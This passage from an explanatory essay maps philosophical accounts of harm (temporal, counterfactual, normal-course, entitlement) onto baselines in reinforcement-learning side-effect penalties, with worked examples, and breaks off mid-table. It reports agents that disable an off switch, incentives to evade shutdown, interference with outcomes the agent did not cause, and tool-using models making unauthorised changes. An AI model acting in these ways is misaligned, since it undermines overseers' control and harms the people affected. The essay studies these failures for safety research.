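# Philosophical accounts of harm and the baselines of AI side-effect penalties

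## What is a baseline in the theory of harm, and in a penalty for side effects?

On most philosophical accounts, to harm someone is to leave them worse off than in some other case, which philosophers call the baseline. Researchers who build artificial agents use the same word for a related purpose. An agent that has learned one job may damage things unrelated to that job, and one remedy is to subtract from its score a penalty that grows with how far it has changed the world. The baseline is then the state of the world, or the course of events, from which the designer chooses to measure that change.

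A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used this case to introduce the problem of side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and it is still the standard example. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the robot, and call the breakage detrimental but hardly catastrophic. They could have used a different baseline, such as the room as it stood that morning or the room after a normal delivery.

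### Four accounts of harm

Petersen (2020), in *Harm and Criminalization*, separates two questions that any account of harm has to answer. The first is what well-being consists of, and the second is what a harmed person is worse off than, which is called the baseline. Only the baseline matters for now, so money can stand in for well-being.

Suppose that Ana's vase was worth 100 euros this morning, before a removal firm's robot hit it with a box and chipped it. It is now worth 40 euros. A visiting collector would have paid Ana 120 euros for it this afternoon. Vases normally lose about 10 euros' worth of glaze in a house move. The firm had also promised Ana that it would mend an old crack its staff made last month, which would have raised the vase's value to 150 euros.

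On the temporal account, an act harms you if it leaves you worse off than you were before. Immerman says in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* that perhaps the account's biggest attraction is that it requires no claims about what would have happened otherwise. Rabenberg notes in *Harm* that Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of the account in 1990 and rejected it in 2011. Unruh (2022) argues in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* that the temporal account is more plausible than its better-known counterfactual rival.

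On the most popular account, the counterfactual account, an act harms you if you would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone: an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest world where the event does not occur. The closest world is, roughly, the one that differs only in the event's absence and whatever follows from that absence. Immerman prefers a variant, the worse-than-nothing account, which compares the act with the agent doing nothing to you.

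On the normal-course account, an act harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would be in the normal or expected course of events. Petersen attributes a "normal baseline" to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, though Feinberg seems to accept it only where somebody had a duty to help, as with a drowning swimmer.

On the entitlement account, an act harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would be if you had received what you were morally owed. Immerman discusses a similar account, in which the baseline is how well off you would be if the agent had done "the moral minimum", which means meeting every obligation and doing no more than that.

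| Account | Comparison case | Value of the vase there | Ana's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | This morning | 100 | 60 |
| Counterfactual | The robot misses the vase and the collector buys it | 120 | 80 |
| Normal-course | An ordinary house move | 90 | 50 |
| Entitlement | The firm is careful and mends the old crack | 150 | 110 |

On all four accounts the robot harmed Ana, and they differ only over how much. If the chip had been smaller and the vase were still worth 95 euros, the robot would have harmed her on the temporal, counterfactual and entitlement accounts but not on the normal-course account, because an ordinary move would have left the vase worth less than that.

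Some philosophers define harm without a comparison. Rabenberg describes Seana Shiffrin's view that a harm is a condition that conflicts badly enough with a person's will. Such a view needs no baseline and has no obvious counterpart in the penalties described below.

Philosophers also distinguish pro tanto harm, which is harm in one respect, from overall harm, and this distinction applies to all four accounts. Suppose the robot chipped the vase while beating out a fire in Ana's curtains. Ana is worse off with respect to the vase but much better off overall, because her house didn't burn down. Hanna's definition is explicitly about overall harm, which Immerman discusses under the name "ultima facie" harm. Harm is also relative to a person. In Immerman's example, a candidate makes a devastating point in a debate, which helps one person and harms another.

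### The agent and its penalised reward

Most work on side-effect penalties is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the world is in some state $s_t$, which describes everything the model covers. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with a probability that depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

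The penalties need one special action, the no-op, which stands for the agent doing nothing for one step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. They then replace the task reward with

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\cdot d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, and the deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between the actual state and the baseline state as a number. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that number weighs against the task. The subtracted term is the side-effect penalty, which some researchers call an impact measure or an impact regularizer.

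A side-effect penalty subtracts an amount from the agent's reward instead of forbidding the agent to change things. Krakovna and colleagues explain why with two examples. An agent crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by taking a slightly longer path, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Suppose that the detour reduces the reward by 2 points, that the omelette earns 50, and that breaking either the vase or the eggs brings a penalty of 5. The agent then goes around the vase but breaks the eggs, which is what its designers want. A ban on all irreversible changes would have ruled out the omelette, however large the reward.

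Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reviewed existing proposals and found that most fit this pattern. A designer can choose the baseline, deviation measure and scale separately. The first two choices correspond fairly well to Petersen's two questions about harm. The baseline specifies what the outcome is worse than, and the deviation measure, like a theory of well-being, determines which differences count.

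### Three baselines on one timeline

The robot is in a room with a closed door, a vase, and a candle that burns down by one centimetre per step whatever the robot does. At step 0 the candle is 10 centimetres tall. The robot opens the door between steps 0 and 1, and knocks over the vase between steps 1 and 2. The designer has to decide what the room at step 2 should be compared with.

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began, $s_0$. The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues write it $s_t^{(0)}$, where the number in brackets is the step from which the agent does nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

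| At step 2 | Door | Vase | Candle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | open | broken | 8 cm |
| Starting-state baseline | closed | whole | 10 cm |
| Initial inaction baseline | closed | whole | 8 cm |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | open | whole | 8 cm |

The actual room differs from the starting state in all three columns, including the candle, which the robot never touched. It differs from the initial inaction baseline in the door and the vase, the only things the robot has changed so far. It differs from the stepwise baseline only in the vase.

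Now let the robot stand still for a step. At step 3 the candle is 7 centimetres tall, and the stepwise baseline is a room with an open door, a broken vase and a 7-centimetre candle, which is exactly the actual room. The deviation is zero. Measured from the initial inaction baseline, the door and the vase still count at step 3, and they will count at every later step until the robot puts them right or the run ends. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who introduced the stepwise baseline, wanted this result: each effect enters the penalty once, and standing still costs nothing. (Designers who use this baseline usually add an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on, so that effects which arrive late also count.)

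Turner and colleagues also explain what a designer assumes when choosing each baseline. A penalty makes sense only if the world is already in fairly good order for human purposes, so that a random disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. With the starting-state baseline, the designer assumes that this order lies in the state the agent found. With the initial inaction baseline, the designer assumes that it lies in the processes already under way at the start. With the stepwise baseline, the designer assumes that those processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does, as people do when they adjust to a robot in their building.

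### Turning a difference into a number

The two main deviation measures compare what an agent could still do from the actual state with what it could have done from the baseline state. Counting altered objects would be a crude measure, since a candle moved an inch would count as much as a broken vase.

Relative reachability starts from how easily one state leads to another. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that a policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of $y$ from $x$ as

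$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state that the agent already occupies has reachability 1, a distant state has less, and a state it can never get to has 0. If $\gamma_r$ is exactly 1, distance drops out and all that matters is whether the agent can get there at all. The deviation is then the average loss of reachability over every state $y$ that the world can be in. If there are $n$ such states,

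$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s'_t;y)-R(s_t;y),\,0\big).$$

Consider a world with three states: the vase is on the table, on the floor, or in pieces. In one step, the agent can move the vase between the table and the floor, or break it in either place. A broken vase cannot be repaired. With $\gamma_r=0.9$, the reachabilities are as follows.

| From | To table | To floor | To pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
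| Table | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Floor | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pieces | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the baseline state, the vase is on the table. If the agent breaks the vase, the reachability of the table state falls by 1 and that of the floor state by 0.9. The broken state becomes slightly easier to reach, but the formula ignores increases. The deviation is $(1+0.9+0)/3$, or about 0.63. If the agent only moves the vase to the floor, the deviation is $(0.1+0+0)/3$, or about 0.03. The deviation is 19 times as large for breaking the vase as for moving it, even though the measure uses no information about the vase's value.

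Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a number $m$ of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent is not pursuing but might have pursued. For each one, $V_r(s)$ is the most discounted reward that an agent starting from $s$ could collect. Krakovna and colleagues write the measure as an average over these goals:

$$d_{AU}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r}\big|V_r(s'_t)-V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

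This example keeps the same three states and a discount of 0.9, and uses two auxiliary goals. One gives 1 point for every step the vase is whole, and the other gives 1 point for every step it is in pieces. With the vase on the table, an agent with the first goal can collect $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ points. An agent with the second goal can collect only 9, because it takes a step to break the vase. Once the vase is in pieces, they can collect 0 and 10. The deviation is $(|10-0|+|9-10|)/2=5.5$.

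Turner and colleagues, who devised the measure, define it in terms of actions. $Q_r(s,a)$ is the value for goal $r$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The penalty for an action sums, over the auxiliary goals, the absolute difference between $Q_r(s,a)$ and $Q_r(s,\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the no-op. The stepwise comparison is thus part of the formula. They divide the sum by the total value of the no-op, which cancels the units of the auxiliary rewards, and multiply by a weight $\lambda$. In the three-state world, knocking the vase off the table changes the two values from 10 to 1 and from 8.1 to 9, which makes a sum of 9.9 against a no-op total of 18.1. With their default weight of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.37, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task in most of their experiments.

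Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random, so the designer did not have to guess the right ones. In their experiments on small grid-like worlds, five random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. For example, smashing a vase or wrecking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve.

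The two formulas also differ in which changes they count. Relative reachability uses the truncated difference, $\max(\cdot,0)$, so it counts only losses, while attainable utility uses the absolute difference and so counts gains too. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can use either function in either measure. With absolute differences, the broken vase scores 0.67 on relative reachability instead of 0.63, and with truncated differences it scores 5 on attainable utility instead of 5.5.

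Turner and colleagues penalise the absolute difference from the baseline, which includes gains as well as losses, to discourage agents from evading shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, an agent that evades the switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. This is a gain relative to the baseline, so a penalty on losses alone would miss it.

Neither function lets gains offset losses. The truncated difference ignores a gain, and the absolute difference adds it to the total. Both functions therefore count the chip in full when the robot chips the vase while saving the house. In the philosophers' terms, these measures are closer to a sum of harms in single respects than to a measure of overall harm. This comparison is an interpretation of the formulas and does not come from the papers that proposed them.

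### Where the penalties came from

Amodei and colleagues stated the problem of side effects in its modern form in 2016. A designer who worries that a robot will break a vase can always attach a negative reward to breaking it, but nobody can list everything else the robot might damage, such as electrical sockets or walls. Amodei and colleagues therefore proposed penalising "change to the environment" in general, and sketched two ways to measure it. The first was the distance between the present state and the initial state, which uses the starting state as the baseline. The second was a comparison with the future under a passive policy, such as the robot standing still, which is the idea of an inaction baseline.

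Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out an inaction baseline for a much more powerful system. Their agent maximises $U=u-\mu R$, where $u$ is the task, $R$ the penalty for impact and $\mu$ a scaling factor. They keep $u$ bounded so that a huge success cannot make up for a huge impact. The baseline is a world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. One of their versions of $R$ describes the world by millions or billions of assorted variables (air pressure in Dhaka, night-time brightness at the South Pole) and measures how far turning the AI on shifts the probabilities of their values. A robot that never moves can still be in somebody's way, so, as Lindner and colleagues observe,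 a world without the agent is not quite the same as one in which the agent only ever takes the no-op.

Jan Leike and colleagues published a set of small test worlds for experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one of them, an agent has to reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. By then most approaches measured side effects against inaction. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in the first version of their paper in 2018. The following year, Turner and colleagues generalised it to attainable utility and added the stepwise baseline. A later version of the Krakovna paper adopted a variant of that baseline and compared combinations of baseline and measure.

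Most current agents are language models that use software tools. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects when evaluating finished systems. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven models worked through 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The paper compares the changes made in each run with a list of those permitted for that task, and counts any others as unauthorised.

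Penalties still appear in this newer setting. In the experiments in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do favours for one another, and some of these favours damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the cases designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. That penalty targets a kind of harm the experimenters chose in advance, whereas the reinforcement-learning penalties are meant to cover damage that nobody thought to list.

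## Which account of harm does each side-effect baseline adopt?

The starting-state baseline matches the temporal account of harm, and both inaction baselines match the worse-than-nothing account. No standard baseline matches the usual counterfactual account, even though an inaction baseline is a counterfactual. These pairings come from comparing the definitions, and the papers that introduced the baselines do not make them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) came closest in *Counterfactual harm*, where they turned the counterfactual account into a formula that compares an action with a chosen default action, and applied it to drug doses and investments.

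| Account of harm | What a person's situation is compared with | Matching side-effect baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Her situation before the act | Starting state |
| Worse-than-nothing | Her situation if the agent had done nothing to her | Initial inaction (the act is the whole deployment) and stepwise inaction (the act is one step) |
| Usual counterfactual | Her situation if the agent had done whatever it would otherwise have done | None |
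| Normal-course | Her situation in the normal course of events | None |
| Entitlement | Her situation if she had received what she was owed | None |

### The starting state

The temporal account compares a person's state before and after, and the starting-state baseline does the same for the whole world. Neither considers what caused a change, which is why the baseline penalizes the robot for the burning candle.

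Immerman distinguishes this simple temporal account from a causal one, on which an act harms you only if it causes you to be worse off than you were before. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a causal account with a historical baseline. A penalty based on this account would still measure from the starting state but would penalize the robot only for changes it caused, so the vase would count and the candle would not. The designer would then need a separate rule for deciding which changes the robot caused. In practice, designers get that rule by switching to an inaction baseline.

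The temporal account and the starting-state baseline also use different earlier times for comparison. Suppose a household robot straightens the bent wheel of Ana's bicycle on Monday and scratches the frame on Tuesday, leaving the bicycle in better condition than it was on Sunday. On the temporal account, scratching the frame harmed Ana. But the robot receives no penalty if the penalty covers only losses in the bicycle's overall condition since Sunday.

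A baseline that was reset to the current state before every action would fit the account better. Alex Turner considered one in the comments on Victoria Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). He liked the idea but thought it would give agents a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because a running agent has all its abilities and letting somebody switch it off would count as a very large change.

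### Worse than nothing, or worse than the alternative

Immerman calls the usual counterfactual account the worse-than-the-alternative account, and uses an example to separate it from the worse-than-nothing account. Ben bops Ana on the shoulder. If he hadn't, he would have pulled her hair. If he had done nothing to her, he would have pestered the person in the next seat. Ana's welfare is 10 if Ben leaves her alone, 8 after the bop and 5 after the hair-pulling. Ben benefits Ana on the usual account, which compares the bop with the hair-pulling (8 against 5), but harms her on the worse-than-nothing account, which compares the bop with leaving her alone (8 against 10).

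The usual account can also imply that a harmless act is harmful. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, describes someone who cheers up a sad friend with kind words. Otherwise, they would have offered to take her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up more. On the usual account, the kind words harmed her.

A side-effect baseline modelled on the usual account would have to predict what the agent would have done instead, perhaps by rerunning its policy with the chosen action removed. If a robot broke a vase, and its next-best plan would have broken the vase and a lamp, the penalty would be zero. In all the standard baselines, the designer instead sets the no-op as the comparison, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. A robot trained to hurry across rooms may almost never stand still, but the designer still compares its actions with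 standing still.

Immerman argues for the worse-than-nothing account from the conditions a good harm baseline should meet. It should hold fixed everything external to the act, replace the act with something neutral, and allow that people can harm while doing their duty and fail in their duty without harming. Doing nothing to a person meets these conditions because it describes behaviour in non-moral terms.

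The phrase "doing nothing" is still a little imprecise, because even breathing in a shared room uses up some of the other people's oxygen. It may have to mean doing virtually nothing, or else neither helping nor harming. The second reading would be useless to a designer, who would need a test for harm before defining the no-op.

Immerman also specifies that the period of doing nothing is the same as the period of the act. If his son knocks over his sister's Lego tower, the relevant period is when he knocked it over. The account can therefore match two baselines, depending on what the designer treats as the act. Treating the whole deployment as the act gives the initial inaction baseline, and treating each step as an act gives the stepwise baseline.

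The no-op is slightly stricter than the comparison in Immerman's later paper, where the agent does nothing *to the person*. That comparison allows Ben to pester the neighbour, and a no-op does not. The no-op is closer to the earlier paper's account, on which you harm someone if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing at all. The two comparisons give different results only when the agent's treatment of somebody else would have affected the person in turn.

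### What designers want from a baseline

In the discussion of the 2020 post, a commenter pointed out that what happens by default is sometimes terrible, as when a car will kill a pedestrian unless it brakes or swerves, and asked whether a measure should account for that. Vika replied that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. It filters out effects that the agent did not cause, because penalising those would give the agent a reason to interfere with them. If someone dies while the agent is not deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

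In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna put the same point in causal terms, saying that any difference from the world in which the agent does nothing counts as caused by the agent. This is close to Immerman's requirement that a baseline hold external factors fixed. Immerman arrived at that requirement by testing accounts of harm against intuitions about cases, while Krakovna arrived at her view by looking for bad incentives.

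The same reply explains why the last two rows of the table have no matching baseline. For a normal-course or entitlement baseline, the designer has to specify what normally happens, or what the agent owes to whom. Krakovna observes that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each new environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid. Researchers have suggested baselines of this kind. For example, Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing a self-driving car with one that follows the road. None of these baselines has become standard.

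### Standing still and never being there

Armstrong and Levinstein defined their baseline as the AI never being deployed, and Krakovna treats doing nothing as analogous to that. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) also consider a version in which the AI outputs something we would regard as doing nothing, such as an empty string.

Comparing an agent with a no-op and comparing it with never having been deployed lead to different conclusions wherever people rely on the agent. Suppose a hospital has given its porters' work to a delivery robot, which brings half of the medicines late. If the robot stood still all day, no medicines would arrive, so it does much good compared with the no-op. If the hospital had never bought it, the porters would have delivered everything on time, so it does harm compared with never being deployed. Switching the robot off is enough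 to make it do nothing, but "never deployed" refers to whatever the hospital would have done instead of using it. The usual counterfactual account of harm makes this second comparison.

Marklund and colleagues model the agent's absence directly. A Markov decision process normally has one table of transition probabilities for each action. They add another table, $P_\emptyset$, for the world without the agent, in which people carry on with their own activities. The baseline value, $V^\emptyset$, is the expected discounted reward in that world, scored by what the designer really wants, and performance below it is detrimental.

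A second reference point shows how bad the shortfall is. Orthogonal value, $V^\perp$, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences, such as one in which every state is drawn at random. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V\le \eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

In the worked example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid. The designer wants to be near one place and away from another. Orthogonal value is 0 and baseline value is about 7.8. The designer would get about 4.1 of that if the world stayed as it was when the agent became available. The other 3.7 comes from improvements that people would go on making.

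With these figures, the temporal account and a comparison with the agent's absence can give different results. Suppose an agent achieves 6. The designer is better off than in a frozen world, so there is no harm relative to the starting state. But the agent has prevented almost half of the progress that people would have made without it. Its performance is detrimental, and $\eta$-catastrophic for any $\eta$ up to about 0.23.

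Marklund and colleagues note that they use their baseline to evaluate an agent's performance, whereas side-effect researchers use one to measure and constrain its impact. This makes the Marklund baseline more like a philosopher's harm baseline, because anything below it is worse by somebody's preferences.

### Baselines in recent work

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, chose it for an agent that has to get past large water vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. They chose it for the same reasons as Turner and colleagues: it penalizes each effect once and does not penalize inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation, the method for which Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline, by replacing the value functions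 with arbitrary scoring functions and recalibrating the penalty's weight as the agent runs.

Other recent papers let the user choose the comparison. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's utility is the outcome of an action minus a weighted harm rate, which depends on a reference action. The user can fix that action in advance or take it from an existing policy. Using no treatment as the reference gives a worse-than-nothing comparison, while using a hospital's usual treatment gives one closer to the normal-course account. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites the usual counterfactual account, but its formula compares the decision with a default decision rather than with what the agent would otherwise have done.

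*RLVP* (2026) penalises specific actions that a program can check, such as executing a destructive command, so its penalty needs no baseline state. Under its design rules, developers should penalise only what the agent does, never its failure to make progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. Agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome completed no tasks in any training run.

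### Where the match is inexact

Harm requires a victim, but the standard penalties have no term for one. The two main deviation measures count what the agent could still do, which is why Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner gives the example of an agent that breaks vases on the other side of the planet. A calculation of the agent's own options would not include this loss, although the vases' owners would be worse off. Accounts of harm also apply separately to each person an act affects, whereas a penalty is a single number.

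These penalties do not measure welfare either. On AXRP, Krakovna described Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The physical movement is the same whatever the water is, but the spill matters if the water is special in some way, while perhaps nobody minds if it is ordinary. Krakovna concluded that a useful impact measure probably has to include some information about human preferences, for example as weights on the options it covers.

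Verdicts about harm also tend to concern past actions, while a penalty guides a choice the agent has yet to make. Naiff and Goel point out that this affects what the designer has to model. Comparing two possible next steps requires only a forecast of each, but comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted requires counterfactual reasoning, because the agent did act.

### From a verdict to an incentive

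An account of harm gives a verdict on an act, but an agent has to choose between acts. How the baseline affects that choice depends on the function that the designer applies to the difference. The effect is easiest to see if the agent chooses only once and the penalty measures Ana's welfare directly. Let $u(a)$ be the task reward for action $a$, $w(a)$ Ana's welfare after it, and $b$ her welfare in the comparison case. The designer can then score each action in three ways:

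$$\text{signed: } u(a)-\beta\,(b-w(a))$$
$$\text{truncated: } u(a)-\beta\max(b-w(a),\,0)$$
$$\text{absolute: } u(a)-\beta\,|b-w(a)|$$

A removal robot has to get a box through Ana's hall. If it drags the box straight through, it chips her vase, earns a reward of 9 and leaves her welfare at 3. If it detours through the garden, it earns a reward of 7 and leaves her welfare at 6. If it clears the hall first, which is quicker than the detour and makes her house tidier, it earns a reward of 8 and leaves her welfare at 10.

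If the robot did nothing, Ana's welfare would be 6, so the worse-than-nothing baseline is 6. On the usual counterfactual account, the baseline might be 3, if the robot would otherwise have taken another route and done equal damage. On the entitlement account, it might be 10, if the firm had promised to clear the hall. With $\beta=1$, the scores are as follows.

| Difference | Baseline | Drag | Detour | Clear | Robot's choice |
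|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 3 | 9 | 10 | 15 | Clear |
| Signed | 6 | 6 | 7 | 12 | Clear |
| Signed | 10 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Clear |
| Truncated | 3 | 9 | 7 | 8 | Drag |
| Truncated | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Clear |
| Truncated | 10 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Clear |
| Absolute | 3 | 9 | 4 | 1 | Drag |
| Absolute | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | Detour |
| Absolute | 10 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Clear |

With the signed difference, the baseline is a constant, so changing it raises or lowers all three scores by the same amount and the robot always clears the hall. A baseline of 3 wrongly implies that dragging the box would not harm Ana, but it does not make the robot behave any worse. Richens and colleagues use the same fact about medical treatments, where the treatment with the greatest advantage over no treatment also has the best expected outcome.

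With the truncated difference, the baseline is a threshold. The robot incurs a penalty for leaving Ana below it and gains nothing by leaving her further above it. Here the wrong verdict does lead to wrong behaviour, because at a baseline of 3 dragging the box incurs no extra penalty and earns the highest reward. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines harm with such a threshold. An act causes harm only if the outcome has a lower utility than some default, and the amount of harm is roughly the difference between the two. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also relies on a default utility.

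Even when the verdict is correct, the robot can still choose wrongly if the penalty is too small. With a baseline of 6 and $\beta$ reduced to 0.1, the truncated scores are 8.7, 7 and 8, so the robot drags the box.

When the penalty is the absolute difference from the baseline, the robot picks the action that leaves Ana exactly at the baseline in all three cases. A baseline of 6 classifies every action correctly: dragging the box would harm her, the detour would leave her as she was, and clearing the hall would benefit her. The robot still takes the detour, because it is penalized as much for an improvement as for damage of the same size.

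Krakovna and colleagues found a similar contrast in an experiment with an off switch, which would end the run before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. All the agents compared used the initial inaction baseline. Those with truncated versions of relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, and those with absolute versions left it alone. This supports Turner and colleagues' reason for penalising gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues add that the absolute difference can also make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable changes.

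Tong and colleagues gave their agent a truncated penalty and a signed term, both measured against the no-op. In one of their test worlds, the vat with the trapped person stood on the shortest route to the goal. An agent with only the task reward smashed the vat to get past, which freed the person 98.7% of the time. When they added the truncated penalty, the agent almost always left the vat whole, and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. A signed term for the trapped person's prospects raised it to 99.8%. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the sign, because the signed term also values the world from the other person's position.

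In runs of many steps, a signed difference from the starting state or the initial inaction baseline still cancels out, because the agent cannot alter either baseline. This assumes that the agent cannot change how long the run lasts. With the stepwise baseline, however, each comparison begins from a state that the agent's earlier actions helped to produce, so the agent can influence the standard the designer applies to its next action.

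## What goes wrong when change is measured from the starting state?

A patient has a disease that is making her steadily worse. Her doctor gives her a treatment that slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Immerman calls this case Slow Decline and thinks the treatment plainly benefits her. The simple temporal account implies that it harms her. Suppose her health was 10 before the treatment and is 6 afterwards, and would have been 2 without it. The account implies a harm of 4 because her health fell from 10 to 6, even though she is 4 points healthier than she would have been untreated.

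According to Immerman, the disease and the treatment both affect the patient's later state, so comparing it with the earlier state can't separate their effects. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing patients who received a treatment with patients who did not. Immerman therefore requires a baseline to hold external factors constant. The disease is external because the treatment didn't cause it and it would have persisted either way. A second illness brought on by the treatment would not be external, so the comparison case should leave it out.

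### A wrong verdict and a right choice

An artificial agent now takes the doctor's place. Its penalty is the distance between the patient's health and the baseline, with $\beta=1$, and it earns no reward for treating her.

| Action | Health afterwards | Distance from the starting state (10) | Distance from the inaction baseline (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 8 | 0 |

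When change is measured from the starting state, treatment brings the smaller penalty, so the agent treats her. The account is wrong about the treatment, but the agent still chooses correctly, because it only has to rank its options and 6 is closer to 10 than 2 is. The inaction baseline does worse here if the penalty is the absolute difference, because the agent would then withhold the treatment unless its task reward for giving it exceeded 4.

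The agent treats the patient because her disease is moving her away from the starting state, and slowing it lowers the agent's penalty. This is interference, in which an agent lowers its penalty by preventing a change it did not cause. It is welcome in Slow Decline only because the change is a disease.

Unruh discusses a case called Delayed Recovery, in which a patient is about to recover when a doctor gives her a drug that delays it. Say her health is 4 and would rise to 9 overnight, but the drug would keep it at 4. She is no worse off than before, so the temporal account seems to imply that the drug does her no harm. An agent penalised for distance from the starting state would give her the drug, since the penalty is 0 with the drug and 5 if she recovers naturally. Delayed Recovery is a much better guide to the engineers' problem than Slow Decline is.

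A truncated penalty on health would remove the incentive, because the patient's health is at least 4 in both outcomes. But the usual deviation measures track what the agent can still bring about, and many changes that people want reduce that, such as eating a meal, which can't be undone.

### The Sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a small grid world modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end eats the dish if it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the run. It can get there by pushing the dish off the belt or, in the same number of steps, by going left and then down, which leaves the dish alone.

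The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future reward of each action in each state and updates it with experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 runs. The share of random exploratory actions fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000 runs and then stayed there. The experimenters scored the last 100 runs with a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer really wants. They scaled the scores so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means interference.

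For each penalty, they tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score. They averaged results over 20 random seeds and used the same procedure in their other test worlds.

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Attainable utility | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
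| Unreachability | no interference | near 1 | near 1 |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to prefer either route and mostly left the dish alone. Adding relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline therefore made the agent perform worse than it did with no safety measure. Poor tuning can't explain the zeros, because the experimenters chose $\beta$ by the hidden score and even the best of eight values produced interference. However, the agent loses no time or reward by removing the dish, so the experiment establishes the direction of the incentive but gives little idea of how much reward an agent would give up to interfere. The inaction baselines also had a perfect simulator to compute what would follow from a no-op.

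The third and simplest measure, unreachability, is one minus the reachability of the baseline state from the actual state, or $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$. A smaller restaurant with four states shows why this measure avoids the problem. The dish can be at the start of the belt, further along it, on the counter, or eaten. The robot can move the dish from the belt to the counter and from the counter to the later position on the belt, but never back to the start. With $\gamma_r=1$, reachability is 1 if a state can be reached and 0 if it can't. All four states are reachable from the start of the belt, three from the counter, and only one after the diner has eaten.

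| At the end of the run | Relative reachability, from the starting state | Unreachability, from the starting state | Relative reachability, from initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diner has eaten | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| The dish is on the counter | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

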